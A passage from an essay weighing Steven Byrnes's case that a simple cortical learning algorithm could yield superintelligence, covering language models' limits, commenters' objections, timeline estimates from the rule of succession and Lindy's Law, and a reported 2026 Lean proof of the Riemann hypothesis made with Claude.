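The model repeats this block dozens of times, with different weights in each copy. Training adjusts all the weights by the same rule that trained the classifier, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next word. Engineers cut pictures into patches and treat each patch as a word, and they do much the same with short stretches of sound.

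So one block, repeated and trained by one rule, can handle very different kinds of input. Before 2017, advocates of a simple cortical algorithm could only argue in the abstract that this was possible. At least one learning system now does it, which makes premise 3 more plausible.

The example of large language models also makes the cortex less necessary as a guide to building AI, because engineers took little of their design from it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* traces artificial networks back to a 1943 model of the neuron as an on-off switch, which the historian Matthew Cobb calls "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems. Backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience. But Hebb's idea about strengthening connections inspired the first artificial network that could learn, and studies of cats' visual cortex inspired convolutional networks.

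Engineers have sometimes discovered a learning algorithm before anyone knew the brain used it. In the 1980s Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described a way of learning from the difference between successive predictions of reward. People realised only years later that the brain's dopamine system uses it, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Somebody working on computers could likewise discover the cortical algorithm and learn afterwards that the cortex uses it.

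People seem to learn from far less data than language models do. The article's author passed a driving test after about 50 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles and can still drive in circles for no clear reason. This difference could mean that the cortex has a better algorithm, or, as Marblestone suggests in the article, that people may only be better at learning what matters in the human world because of their innate biases. If Marblestone is right, much of the advantage comes from the steering subsystem, and a copy of the cortex's algorithm would not have it.

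### Why Byrnes expects language models to stop short

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, even with tools, images, sound and further training added. His yardstick is whether AIs can found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year without human help, as groups of people can. No AI could do that in June 2025, when he published the post.

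Byrnes attributes nearly all of language models' power to imitation. They learn to write what people would write in the same context, which gives them a lot of skill quickly, but he thinks it naturally limits them to what people already know. People learn from each other differently. Someone who hears a remark they don't understand will usually ask about it instead of repeating it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, and Byrnes doubts that a language model trained on no grammatical text would do the same.

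He expects a cortex-like AI to start from nothing and work things out, and to need a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years starts when the new method first does something impressive that language models can't, and he says most of the work comes before that point.

That starting point moves as language models improve. Each advance raises the standard a new method must meet to impress anyone, and so shortens the remaining distance to superintelligence. This makes the estimate easier to satisfy but less informative about how long the whole project will take.

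Commenters on the post criticized the idea of a sudden jump. The one who had predicted inefficient early versions also expected developers to combine them with language models. This commenter argued that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, somebody would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automated big parts of AI research. Byrnes replied that adding imitation would hurt, just as a woman would learn less if a module in her head made her repeat whatever she heard. The commenter answered that people do learn from predicting one another, and that it hardly matters whether this is called imitation.

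Byrnes also compared language models to the older Go programs that played fairly well, and his new method to the program that beat the champions. The commenter pointed out that this implies a different future from the one Byrnes describes. Under the analogy, language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, and their successor would then pass the best humans using vast computing resources.

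Another commenter noted that evolution works in small steps, each useful by itself. The brain's method might therefore consist of, say, 20 separate innovations, and an AI with only some of them would be expensive or mediocre for years. Someone replied that engineers also developed the steam engine in steps, yet a person copying a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in. Either could happen, depending on which pieces researchers find first.

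A commenter who had modelled the basal ganglia suggested that language models lack anything like the structures beneath the cortex and may need them, so general AI may turn out to be a language model with some additions. In that case, developers would already have a substitute for the cortex and would not need the cortical algorithm.

AI's results on Byrnes's business test still support his view. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites AI's continuing struggle to run a business, alongside an OpenAI breakthrough in mathematics, and gives four reasons why general AI could still be a long way off. In 2026 Byrnes still believed that language models lack a human ability to figure things out over long periods, but he found it hard to predict from this what they would fail to do. That makes the belief difficult to test, though his claim about a ceiling was more specific.

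### The Riemann hypothesis

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes uses the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, to answer people who say that if a much better kind of AI were possible, somebody would have found it. Mathematicians have not proved the hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize. He writes that their failure does not mean the proof has to be complicated, because many proofs are elegant in hindsight.

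In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. By October AI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked the proof.

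On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, made with Claude, of the full Riemann Hypothesis. It is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

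Byrnes was right that a long record of failure says little about the future. The rule of succession, which earlier gave a 9% chance of finding the cortical algorithm within five years, would have given the Riemann hypothesis a 0.6% chance in November 2025:

1 / (166 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.6%

One case can't discredit the rule, especially a case that is famous because it succeeded. But Claude helped prove the hypothesis in November after failing to prove it in August, and the rule can't account for a new kind of researcher.

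The proof gives much less support to his idea that the answer may be simple. It is 17 million lines long, which is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions took up more than 250,000 pages and that no readable paper exists. Somebody may yet find a short proof, since a long proof only sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. But for now this is an example of a hard problem with an enormous solution.

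The progress of large language models changes what premise 3 requires. Simplicity mattered because people can't find or check very complicated algorithms. If machines can, a cortical algorithm with many parts might also be within reach of foreseeable research.

The proof is also evidence that language models are not limited to existing human knowledge, because nobody knew how to prove the hypothesis. Byrnes could answer that Claude had a lot of human help. Torres summarises a *Quanta* report that describes months of repeated, expert-guided work and quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio saying that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. That is a fair answer, but a system that can combine 50 years of a field's work into something new is doing more than repeating what people wrote.

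None of this means that the cortical algorithm is close. The Riemann hypothesis had an exact, agreed statement, and Lean can check each step of a proof, but nobody has an exact statement of what the cortex computes. A half-right theory of the cortex usually yields a weak simulation, and researchers can't tell from it which half to keep. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that, before the Riemann proof, OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. Finding the cortical algorithm is probably more like doing those things than like proving a given statement.

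### How long would a new paradigm take?

One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* thought Byrnes's dates made little sense without language models. The commenter wrote that people expect general AI soon only because language models have succeeded, and that neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. The commenter asked why anything better should arrive within five or ten years if language models stall.

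Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI, gave an answer in May 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb which holds that something will probably go on for about as long as it has already lasted. If the last big advance came a years ago, the chance of another within t years is

t / (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old, so there was an even chance of something equally important within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the 25% point comes after about five years. The formula is almost the same as the rule of succession, so the odds for the cortical algorithm stay as they were:

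| Event | Years so far | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance as big as the transformer | 9 | 36% | 74% |
| Advance as big as deep learning | 16 | 24% | 61% |
| Discovery of the cortical algorithm | 48 | 9% | 34% |

Alexander's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks general AI is far away because it needs new ideas. He adds that the field has more researchers than ever and that AI will increasingly help them, so he expects the next advance sooner than the formula suggests. But the formula only estimates when an advance of a certain size will come. It doesn't show that the advance would be enough for general AI, and it gives no reason to think it would come from studying the cortex.

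Better-funded companies are already pursuing rival approaches. Transformer's article describes AMI Labs, the company of AI researcher Yann LeCun, which wants AI to learn a model of how the world responds to actions. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, has founded a company to build AI that learns by trial and error without imitating people. Each company has raised more than a billion dollars. LeCun's designs are loosely inspired by the brain, but neither company is trying to work out what the layers of the cortex do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

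Alexander also thinks a new paradigm would continue from where language models stopped. Companies would try the proposals they already have, find one that worked, and keep scaling. Byrnes expects a jump, because the new method he envisions would start from random weights and improve very quickly. A reader of Astral Codex Ten used Byrnes's reasoning against Alexander, arguing that more training can't turn a system built to imitate into one that keeps learning, because such a system has to learn that way from the start. Another reader thought the architecture had to change. If either reader is right, a successor could not simply inherit a language model's abilities.

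A cortical algorithm could still use the computers that companies have already built. Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that companies spent most of that time scaling up. They would not have to do that again for a cortical algorithm.

### AI agents as researchers

Byrnes expects people to find the new method, using language models as tools like Google or a software library. That was easier to believe before November 2026. In Transformer's article, Marblestone says that a scaled-up language model might invent a way for AI to keep learning after training, "because it's a researcher". He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks it will be too hard for language models to get outside their own paradigm. Others in the article expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. The forum post *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) combines the two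 views. It predicts that transformers will fall short but will speed up the search for a replacement, which could arrive in 2 to 10 years.

In neuroscience, the best-documented uses of AI are narrow, such as software that traces neurons. Neuroscientists also use artificial networks as models of the brain. Ev Fedorenko's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that activity in different networks can be similar and can resemble activity in the brain. This is useful for studying language, which no laboratory animal has, but it doesn't identify the brain's learning algorithm, because networks with different designs can resemble the brain. There is little evidence yet of what AI agents can do when they plan and run neuroscience research by themselves.

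Their likely effect depends on how much of the work happens outside a computer. Suppose that finding the algorithm takes 20 years and building the AI another two, and that emulation takes 22 years and doesn't need the algorithm. The two would arrive together. Now suppose that agents make thinking and programming three times as fast but can't speed up laboratory work, and that half the work of emulation is in the laboratory:

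brain-inspired AI: 22 / 3 ≈ 7 years
emulation: 11 + 11 / 3 ≈ 15 years

Brain-inspired AI now comes eight years earlier, but this assumes that researchers can find the algorithm without new experiments. If half of the 20-year search also has to happen in the laboratory, brain-inspired AI takes 10 + 12 / 3 = 14 years, and the lead nearly disappears.

Researchers who only want a capable AI can test a candidate algorithm by running it to see whether it learns, without showing that the cortex uses it. A language-model agent can run such tests thousands of times. But people building emulations need to know how real synapses change, which someone has to measure in tissue. Agents should therefore speed up brain-inspired AI more than emulation, except where emulation is held up by software, as it is in tracing neurons.

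For the same reason, agents may never study the cortex. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that developers may not need to reverse-engineer the brain, because they understand how their own systems respond to changes much better than they understand how the brain works, and can experiment on those systems much faster. An agent that tests thousands of learning algorithms might find one that surpasses the cortex's and has little in common with it. Brain-inspired AI would then lose its main practical purpose. Brain emulation would keep its purpose, because no other technology aims to preserve a particular person's memories, and people who wanted that would still have to find out how the cortex learns.
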